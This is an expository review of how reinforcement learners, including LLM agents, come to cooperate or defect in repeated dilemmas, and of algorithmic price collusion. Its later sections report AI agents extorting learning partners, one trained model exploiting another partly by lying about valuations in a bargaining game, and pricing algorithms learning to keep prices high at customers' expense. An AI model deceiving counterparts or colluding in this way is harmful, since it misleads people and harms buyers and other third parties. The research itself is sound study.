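Two Q-learners that take turns in the donation game will probably end up defecting if they keep exploring. No one seems to have simulated this exact case, so this prediction is derived from the learning rule. When moves are simultaneous, the rule has two cooperative fixed points, Grim and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Neither is a fixed point when moves alternate, and only Always Defect remains.

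### Waiting for the reply

In the alternating game, a learner that cooperates loses c at once, and any benefit arrives only on the other player's move. If the learner counted only the payoff from its own move, it would record −c for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and would learn to defect even against Tit for Tat. It therefore has to wait for the reply before updating:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r₁ + γr₂ + γ² max Q(s′, a′) ]

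Here r₁ is the payoff from the learner's own move (−c or 0), r₂ is the payoff from the other player's next move (b or 0), and s′ is the situation at the learner's next turn. The discount factor γ applies to each move, so the learner's next turn is discounted by γ². Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, used the same rule for two sellers who take turns setting prices.

### Two learners without memory

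A stateless partner cannot react to the learner's last move. If it cooperates with probability x and M is the larger of the learner's two Q-values, the estimates settle at

Q(C) = −c + γbx + γ²M

Q(D) = γbx + γ²M

Defecting is better by exactly c, whatever x and γ are.

In the simultaneous game, stateless learners can cooperate because their estimates lag behind, which lets both return to cooperation at the same moment after a breakdown. When moves alternate, only one learner can switch at a time. Suppose A and B both prefer to defect, and B's Q(D) is the first to fall below its Q(C), so B cooperates. A's last defection then earns b, which raises A's Q(D), so A defects again. Each time A does this, B's Q(C) falls, until B goes back to defecting. Without a random move, they can never return to mutual cooperation, as long as their estimates lie within the range of values the game can produce.

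A random move can still lead the learners to cooperate. If A happens to cooperate while B is cooperating, A's Q(C) rises and may overtake its Q(D). Only a simulation could show how often this happens, but the lag seems to support cooperation less when moves alternate than when they are simultaneous.

### A partner who reciprocates

Now suppose the partner is fixed and reactive. It cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and q after the learner defects. Cooperating costs the learner c and raises the chance of receiving b on the next move by p − q. It has no later effect, because the partner's following move will depend on whatever the learner does next. Cooperating therefore pays if

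γb(p − q) > c

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the left side is 2.7 against Tit for Tat, where p = 1 and q = 0, so the learner should cooperate. Against a partner who forgives two thirds of defections, p − q is 1/3 and the left side is 0.9, so the learner should defect. Without discounting, cooperating and defecting would be equally good against that partner. At γ = 0.9, cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner forgives less than 63% of defections.

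Learning the best reply to the forgiving partner would be slow. The two Q-values settle only 0.1 apart, at 9.37 for cooperating and 9.47 for defecting. Each of the partner's replies is worth either 2.7 or nothing, and with α = 0.1 this randomness alone makes the estimate for defecting fluctuate by about 0.3.

If the partner explores, taking the wrong action with probability ε, p − q is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Cooperating with a Tit for Tat partner would still be worthwhile at ε = 0.3, but not at ε = 0.35.

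The condition does not depend on what happened before, so even a stateless learner can learn to cooperate with Tit for Tat when moves alternate. In the simultaneous game, Tit for Tat responds one round later, and a stateless learner credits that response to whichever action it takes in that later round.

How a learner assigns credit can shift the threshold. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), independent Q-learners play a donation game in which only one of the two players acts at each meeting. The donor considers the recipient's reputation and the relation between them, and recipients credit what they receive to their own most recent move as a donor. This rule has no discount factor, and each update shrinks the old estimate by a fraction α before adding the new payoff. If two such learners without memory took strict turns, the later benefit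 would therefore count more than the earlier cost, and cooperating with a reactive partner would get the higher estimate if b(p − q) > (1 − α)c. The agents in the study respond to reputations rather than a single partner's last move, so its simulations do not show what two players taking turns would learn.

### Why only Always Defect remains

A fixed point must be a best reply to itself. Park and colleagues proved that when moves alternate, a learner's own previous move makes no difference to its best reply to a memory-one partner. Each action therefore has the same value after CC as after DC (own move first), and the same value after CD as after DD. Unless the two actions tie exactly, a fixed point must prescribe the same action after both outcomes in each pair. Grim and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift both cooperate after CC and defect after DC, so neither can be a fixed point. Firm but Fair fails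 because it defects after CD and cooperates after DD.

Only the four deterministic reactive strategies are left: Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Anti-Tit for Tat. Cooperating is the better reply to a reactive partner when γb(p − q) > c. This condition does not depend on the last move, so the best reply is either to cooperate every time or to defect every time, which rules out Tit for Tat and Anti-Tit for Tat. Against either of the other two strategies, p − q is 0 and defecting saves c, so Always Defect is a best reply to itself and Always Cooperate is not.

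The table gives the learner's Q-values against seven partners for b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Partner's strategy | After partner cooperates: C, D | After partner defects: C, D | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 8.95, 8.06 | 7.06, 9.95 | Tit for Tat |
| Firm but Fair | 8.95, 8.06 | 8.95, 9.95 | Tit for Tat |
| Grim | 8.95, 0 | −1, 0 | Tit for Tat |
| Tit for Tat | 8.95, 7.25 | 8.95, 7.25 | Always Cooperate |
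| Always Cooperate | 13.21, 14.21 | 13.21, 14.21 | Always Defect |
| Anti-Tit for Tat | 10.51, 14.21 | 10.51, 14.21 | Always Defect |
| Always Defect | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Always Defect |

After a Win-Stay, Lose-Shift partner has defected, for example, the learner does best to defect as well. The partner cooperates after both players have defected, so the learner receives 3 on the next move without having given up any payoff.

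The same argument shows that two learners with separate tables cannot have a fixed point in which their strategies differ. At a fixed point, each learner plays a best reply to a memory-one strategy, so both strategies are reactive. Each is then a best reply to a reactive strategy, so both are unconditional. The only best reply to an unconditional strategy is Always Defect, so both learners must play it.

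Meylahn and Schäfer compare Q-learning with an idealised process in which each learner knows its current environment exactly and moves to, or towards, the best reply. If learners in the alternating game switched fully to the best reply each time, any pair of memory-one strategies would reach mutual defection within three updates per player, barring ties. Two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players would switch to Tit for Tat, then Always Cooperate, then Always Defect. In the simultaneous game with these payoffs, they would not switch.

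Softmax learners need no exception for ties. They cooperate with the same probability wherever the gap between the two Q-values is the same. With accurate estimates, the steps above leave the gap at c in every situation, so each learner cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp(c/τ))

For c = 1, the probability of cooperating is 27% at a temperature of τ = 1 and about 3% at τ = 0.3. It does not depend on the discount factor γ or on b, the benefit to the recipient.

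### Longer memory and random turns

A longer memory does not restore a cooperative fixed point. If the partner's choice depends on the last four moves, one of those is the move the learner is about to make, so the learner's best reply depends on at most the three before it. The partner's best reply then depends on at most two, and so on until neither player's choice depends on past moves.

Bhaskar and Vega-Redondo (1998) proved a general version of this result in *Asynchronous Choice and Markov Equilibria*. When two players move alternately and find memory costly, they respond only to what still affects their payoffs. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) replaces the memory cost with small private shocks to the payoffs. These shocks break ties, so a player has no reason to respond to a past event that no longer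 affects payoffs unless someone who moves later will also respond to it. That would require an endless chain of players who remember the event, which is impossible if memory is finite. Simultaneous moves don't require this chain, because two players moving at the same time can give each other a reason to respond.

In the donation game, past moves do not affect later payoffs. A learner that responds only to what affects later payoffs therefore ignores past moves, which leads to Always Defect. This argument does not cover learners with unlimited memory, which a recurrent neural network could in principle have.

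This does not contradict the conjecture by Balabanova and colleagues that longer memory makes the two games more alike, because they considered populations that evolve in small steps, not deterministic fixed points.

A random order of moves changes the reward for cooperating but not the fixed points. If each player is equally likely to lead every time, the partner may lead several times, or not at all, before the learner's next turn. Cooperating with a reactive partner then pays if

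γb(p − q) / (2 − γ) > c

For b = 3 and γ = 0.9, the left side is 2.45 against Tit for Tat players, who here copy the other player's most recent move. Under strict alternation, it is 2.7. The learner's earlier moves still don't matter once it has moved again, so the same steps lead to Always Defect.

### How learners might still cooperate

If learners stop exploring, their wrong estimates for situations they no longer visit can last forever. Two learners whose tables prescribe Tit for Tat would keep cooperating, because neither would ever see a defection and learn that forgiving it was better. Two learners that always cooperate could also keep cooperating if their estimates for defecting were too low.

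Learners that keep exploring won't necessarily settle on Always Defect either. The fixed-point argument depends on accurate value estimates, but Q-learners with a constant learning rate keep changing theirs. If two actions have nearly equal values, a learner may switch between them often enough to resemble a Generous Tit for Tat player on average. Learners can therefore cooperate for long periods without a cooperative fixed point, much as Park and colleagues' simulated populations cooperated without an evolutionarily stable strategy.

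Training usually begins with a long period of random play, which makes such spells harder to start. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a seller cannot learn to collude while its rival sets prices at random, because a random rival doesn't punish price cuts. Likewise, against a partner who cooperates at random half the time, p − q is 0, and the Q-values settle at 6.1 for cooperating and 7.1 for defecting when γ = 0.9. The learners therefore start out preferring defection in every state, and can learn to reciprocate only as exploration fades.

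### Klein's sellers

Klein's simulations show that Q-learners can overcome this obstacle in a different alternating game. Two sellers of identical products took turns setting prices, and each price lasted two periods. Customers bought only from the cheaper seller, or split equally between the two if the prices matched. Each learner saw only its rival's current price. With seven possible prices from 0 to 1, its table had 49 entries.

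Klein set α = 0.3 and γ = 0.95 and ran 1,000 pairs of sellers for up to 500,000 periods. The sellers started by choosing at random and explored less over time, ending at a rate of one in a million. In 667 runs, they reached what Klein counted as a collusive equilibrium, in which profits were above the competitive level and neither seller could gain by changing its strategy. In 241 of those, they charged 0.5, the price that maximises their joint profit.

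To see what sustained these prices, Klein forced one seller to cut its price at the end of each of the 241 runs. The rival responded with lower prices, and the first seller lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut. Within a few periods, both sellers were back at a price of 0.5.

When Klein allowed 25 prices instead of seven, the learners almost never reached an equilibrium. Most pairs fell into cycles in which they undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply. The same seller always made this costly jump, and the other benefited from it. Average profits still exceeded the competitive level. The journal version, Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), reports the same contrast between few prices and many.

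Letting the sellers also remember their own last price raised average profits moderately. But learning took longer, and fewer pairs reached an equilibrium.

The 667 equilibria meet a weaker standard than a fixed point, because Klein checked only that neither seller could do better from the prices at which the run ended, not that its strategy was best after every possible price. In the theoretical model behind these simulations, by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, sellers must randomise to keep a steady high price in equilibrium after every possible deviation, and Q-learners that have stopped exploring can't randomise. Klein's result therefore supports the possibility that learners in the donation game might also stay cooperative after exploration ends.

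*Artificial Collusion*, a critique in the journal *Management Science*, questions whether this kind of learning matters in practice. It finds that Q-learners reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective.

### Why separable payoffs matter

The donation game's payoffs are separable, meaning that each move adds its own amount, so cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the other player has just done. A seller's profit, by contrast, depends on both current prices. A price of 1/3 captures the whole market and earns 0.22 if the rival charges 1/2, but earns nothing if the rival charges 1/6. A seller therefore has a reason to respond to its rival's last price even if it expects the rival not to react, and a strategy that answers low prices with low prices can be a strict best reply.

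The effect of separability also appears in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Klein's timing, where each player's choice stays in force for two moves and both receive payoffs on every move. Two Tit for Tat players are then at a fixed point if

(T − R) / (T − P) < γ < (P − S) / (R − S)

A player keeps cooperating with a cooperator if γ is above the lower limit, and it prefers to defect against a defector, rather than cooperate first to restore cooperation, if γ is below the upper limit. In a donation game, both limits equal c/b, so no γ lies between them. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, γ would have to be above 1/2 and below 1/3, which is impossible. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1, Tit for Tat is a fixed point for any γ between 1/3 and 1/2.

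Such a range exists only when T + S is less than R + P, which means defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. Even then, very patient players usually fall outside it, because they would rather accept one bad payoff to restore cooperation. Klein's sellers were patient and still colluded, but they had seven prices to choose from and had almost stopped exploring by the end.

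## How can separately trained agents be made to cooperate, and when is that unwanted?

Klein's sellers learned to keep prices high without being designed to cooperate. Other researchers have tried to produce cooperation deliberately. Optimistic starting values can help, but too much exploration undoes their effect. It can work better to pair the learner with a partner that plays a fixed strategy, give it a learning rule that anticipates how its partner will learn, or let it leave and play with someone else.

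### A partner that does not learn

Sandholm and Crites's Q-learners cooperated with Tit for Tat but rarely with each other. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, showed that a player can therefore earn more by not learning at all. They call this player the leader. It fixes its strategy knowing that the other player, a Q-learner they call the follower, will adapt to it. Their players move simultaneously, whereas in the alternating game "leader" means whichever player has the turn.

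They tested two leaders, Bully and Godfather. Bully always takes the action that gives it the highest payoff once the follower has adapted, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means Always Defect. Godfather picks a pair of actions that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. It plays its own action from the pair in the first round and continues as long as the follower plays the other. If the follower deviates, Godfather spends the next round holding down the follower's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Godfather is equivalent to Tit for Tat.

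The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The Q-learners used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 and chose at random in a tenth of all rounds. Littman and Stone ran each pairing 100 times, for 30,000 rounds each time. The table shows what the player in each row earned per round over the last 5,000 rounds.

| | Against a stateless Q-learner | Against a Q-learner that remembers its own last move |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless Q-learner | 1.18 | 1.17 |
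| Q-learner that remembers its own last move | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Always Defect (Bully) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Tit for Tat (Godfather) | 1.38 | 2.95 |

Judging by their average scores, the pairs of Q-learners hardly cooperated, since two players that cooperated only by accident would each average about 1.15. Tit for Tat achieved almost full cooperation with a learner that remembered just one move. That is enough memory because Tit for Tat's next move copies the learner's last one. A stateless learner cannot connect Tit for Tat's retaliation with its own earlier defection, and it cooperated only in some runs.

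A leader with a fixed strategy produces cooperation only if that strategy rewards cooperation. Littman and Stone also tried Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Bully did best, averaging 3.37 compared with 3 for mutual cooperation, because it kept defecting until the learner cooperated.

Clifton and Riché's *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* treats the choice of learning algorithm as a game between the agents' owners. Each owner submits an algorithm and receives its long-run average payoff. The algorithms are in equilibrium if neither owner could gain by submitting a different one. Two independent learners that end up defecting are not in equilibrium if one owner would do better by submitting Tit for Tat.

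Clifton and Riché's algorithm trains one policy to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and another to minimise the partner's reward. It uses the second policy as a punishment, for a limited time, if a statistical test shows that the partner's moves don't fit those of a cooperative learner. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the algorithm reached full cooperation, while a copy paired with an independent learner ended up in mutual defection. Clifton and Riché proved that such algorithms can form an equilibrium when each player can verify how the other learns, but in their simulations the players had to infer this. The approach also requires both players' owners to adopt the same measure of joint welfare beforehand.

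### Learning rules that anticipate learning

A leader works because its partner learns, and LOLA, the method from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, builds this idea into the learning rule. LOLA learners store their chances of cooperating directly, rather than Q-values, and adjust them by gradient ascent, moving them in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected discounted payoffs. An independent learner changes θ₁ so as to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as given. A LOLA learner tries to raise

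V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step and η is its size. This step depends on θ₁, so the learner can choose its strategy partly to influence what the partner learns.

A formula from Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, shows why this matters. Suppose the learner plays a reactive strategy in the donation game, cooperating with probability p after the partner's cooperation and q after its defection. If later payoffs count fully, a partner that also plays a reactive strategy and follows its own gradient becomes more cooperative when

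b(p − q) > c

and less cooperative when the inequality is reversed. This is the alternating game's condition for cooperating with a reactive player, without discounting. With b = 3 and c = 1, widening the gap between p and q from 0.3 to 0.4 would turn the partner's learning towards cooperation. An independent learner gets no credit for this, because it assumes that the partner will stay as it is. LOLA's extra term supplies the credit.

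In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners learned to play something close to Tit for Tat, while pairs of independent gradient learners learned to defect. But the basic version of LOLA needs access to the partner's parameters, and every version assumes that the partner learns in a particular way.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, removed both requirements. Their agent plays a long series of games with an independent learner, which updates its strategy after each batch of games. The agent remembers the whole series and updates its own strategy only at the end, to maximise its total payoff. That total includes any benefit from early moves that make the partner more cooperative later, so the agent can discover by trial and error how its partner learns.

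In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with donation-game payoffs (b = 2, c = 1), the learning-aware agents first learned to extort independent learners, taking the larger share of the payoffs. They did so even when they started with Always Defect. When two such extortioners then trained against each other, each one's strategy led the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

Learning-aware agents cooperated only when their group included both independent learners and other learning-aware agents. The independent learners gave them a reason to abandon mutual defection, and the other learning-aware agents gave them a reason to abandon extortion. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. None of them could observe a partner updating during a series, so they had no evidence that their moves could change what a partner learned.

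Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA's success in the same way. A LOLA learner simulates its partner taking a few independent learning steps, starting from the partner's actual strategy. With few simulated steps, the partner still resembles another LOLA learner, so both influences are present. With 20 steps, it resembles an independent learner, and both LOLA learners then tried to extort each other, which lowered their payoffs.

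### Independent learners with varied partners

Two years later, several of the same researchers found that the special learning rule was unnecessary. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks that take every earlier move in the current game as input. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one strategy with randomly drawn probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced.

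These agents learned to cooperate with each other. One of the two training methods was a standard form of independent learning, although not Q-learning.

Weis and colleagues traced the cause in steps. An agent trained only against the random strategies learned to infer its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. This made it exploitable, and a second agent trained against a frozen copy of it learned to extort it. When two agents that had learned extortion trained together, they moved towards cooperation. Agents in the mixed pool therefore learn quickly within a game, which lets their partners influence them, and slowly across games, which lets them discover how to influence others.

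Removing either condition led to mutual defection, whether agents trained only with another learner or were told at the start whom they were facing. All games lasted exactly 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues consider close enough to an endless game for networks of this size. A larger network that counted the rounds might learn to defect near the end.

Wolfe and Plotkin found that variety in learning rates can also help agents cooperate. They simulated 2,500 gradient learners with reactive strategies, each playing against all the others, with b = 1 and c = 1/2. When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up playing Always Defect. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, it ended up playing Generous Tit for Tat.

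In both cases, the learners first stopped forgiving defection. Slow learners that had begun with a high p still returned cooperation, and if there were enough of them, cooperating increased a learner's payoff and the others raised their own p. Forgiveness then recovered until q reached about 1 − c/b. These learners knew their exact gradients against the whole population, so the result need not hold for a pair of Q-learners with noisy estimates.

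### The option to leave

In the experiments described so far, a player can respond to defection only by defecting. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, let Q-learners leave their partners. Twenty softmax learners played 20 rounds per episode with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each round, either member of a pair could end the partnership, and the program then matched all unattached players at random. Each learner saw only its current partner's last move, even if the partner had made that move against someone else.

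At first the learners defected and changed partners often. They then learned Out-for-Tat, which means staying with a cooperator and leaving a defector. This rule is easy to learn because a learner loses nothing by leaving a defector. Once it had spread, cooperators stayed together and defectors kept losing their partners, so Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate became worthwhile. After 100,000 episodes nearly 80% of the learners cooperated, and the share later levelled off at about 85%. When the program rematched everyone at random, they all soon defected.

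A stranger's last move serves as a simple reputation when agents can see it. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed this information, so a defector could leave and start again with no record of defecting. The learners learned to defect against every new partner, but most then stayed for a second round and cooperated from then on. Cooperation reached about 75% after five million episodes, far more slowly than in the earlier study.

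The initial defection lowers a player's payoff when it changes partners. Suppose a player defects on a cooperating partner, who then leaves. The player gets 5 in that round and 1 in the next, when it and its new partner both defect. The total of 6 equals the payoff from two rounds of cooperation, because the study does not discount later rounds within an episode. One round of initial defection therefore only cancels the gain from defecting on the first partner. The deterrent comes from the further risk that the new partner will keep defecting.

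When Russell and colleagues let behaviour differ in the third round as well, most learners defected for two rounds before cooperating. This deters cheating more strongly, because cheating now brings 7 over three rounds instead of 9. But every new pair loses two rounds of cooperation, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60%. They attribute the drop to the greater variety of strategies, which made it harder to tell lasting partners from exploiters.

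Leung and Turrini warn that softmax exploration may be essential to their result. An ε-greedy learner would keep breaking up good partnerships at a constant rate.

### Language models trained in repeated dilemmas

Large language models are pretrained on a great deal of text about cooperation, but they still learn to defect if reinforcement learning rewards each one only for its own payoffs.

The closest match to two independent learners is an experiment by Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They trained two copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, updating each separately on its own rewards. The prompt gave the payoffs and the last round's moves, and each model chose its move with a single token. All five runs ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of 1.00 for each model.

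Garcia Segura and colleagues then turned one of the two agents into a "shaper", which also saw a count of past outcomes and updated only after its partner had updated several times. The shaper earned 3.96 a round and its partner 0.10, less than the partner would have earned by always defecting. The shaper had cooperated often enough early in training to keep its partner cooperating, and then gradually stopped. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, it used its influence over the partner's learning to lead the partner to cooperate instead.

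Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained more models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They called the two actions A and B and left out the game's name so that the models could not simply recall advice about it. All the models initially scored above the mutual-defection payoff, and all drifted towards defection during training. The training used self-play, with one model in both roles, so it broadens the evidence but does not replicate the result for separate learners.

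To restore cooperation, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, a successor to LOLA that needs far less computation. An action's advantage, A, is the amount by which it turned out better than expected. Ordinary training reinforces the learner's action in round t in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment adds

βγ × A₂(t) × [discounted sum of the learner's own earlier advantages]

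where A₂(t) is the partner's advantage and β sets the weight of the new term. If the learner has been doing well, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. This makes reciprocity part of the training signal.

Models averaged 2.96 a round in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with the extra term and 1.0 without it. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The method also needs the partner's rewards during training, which two companies training their models separately would not normally share.

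The trained model can then serve as a leader in Littman and Stone's sense. When Piche and colleagues froze it and trained a new model against it on selfish rewards, the new model learned to cooperate. A new model trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, which is much larger, learned to exploit that model in a bargaining game, partly by lying about which player valued the goods more.

Studies that only prompt a model to play measure the habits it brings to the game rather than what it would learn from playing, because its payoffs don't change its weights. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models "surprisingly cooperative" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, citing 100-round games played by Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much of the history seven models could see, from no rounds to 80, and links longer recall to less cooperation. *CoopEval*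 (2026) adds mechanisms such as mediation to one-shot dilemmas and compares how well they sustain cooperation. A model that cooperates in such tests may still learn to defect, as Piche and colleagues' models did.

### When the agents are sellers

When two competing sellers cooperate, they keep prices high at their customers' expense. Economists who study pricing software therefore worry about the cooperation that the other experiments tried to produce.

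The best-known simulations are by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two independent Q-learners repeatedly and simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, remembering both prices from the last round. Across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In a typical setting the figure was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

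Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to roughly their old prices within five to seven rounds. The sellers had learned to punish a price cut and then resume cooperating, without communicating or being instructed to do so. Learning this took about 850,000 rounds on average in the typical setting, so the objection that Q-learners collude too slowly to matter to a firm applies here too.

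*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. In the 2020 working-paper version, margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations with local competitors, but did not rise at those without any. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did.

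The software had no effect at local monopolies, which counts against the idea that it just set better prices. The increase also began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit slow learning. But the study infers adoption from the prices themselves and cannot show which algorithms the stations used. Fixed-rule programs that match a rival's price within minutes could also discourage undercutting.

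The two fields use much the same test but draw opposite conclusions. Piche and colleagues check whether their models punish a greedy partner and later return to cooperation, and count this as robustness. Calvano and colleagues treat the same pattern as their evidence that high prices come from collusion rather than a failure to learn. Updating all actions at equal speed destroys cooperation between stateless learners, so it would be a flaw when training agents to cooperate but a safeguard against collusion in pricing.

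Whether cooperation is unwanted depends on whom it harms. Littman and Stone give an example in which two bidders compete for two items, each worth $4 to either of them. If both bid on both items, the price of each rises to $3 and each bidder gains $1 on average. If each bids on a different item, they pay $1 apiece and gain $3 each. The bidders' payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating raises their combined gain by $4. That $4 comes from the auctioneer, who is not in the payoff table and receives $2 instead of $6.

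Littman and Stone were thinking of the US government's auctions of radio frequencies, where bidders had used their bids to threaten one another because explicit communication was illegal. Learning algorithms can also come to threaten one another without any agreement that a court could find. Clifton and Riché's proposal would leave more evidence, because owners would agree on a shared goal before deploying their agents. If the owners ran two competing shops, they would be agreeing to fix prices.
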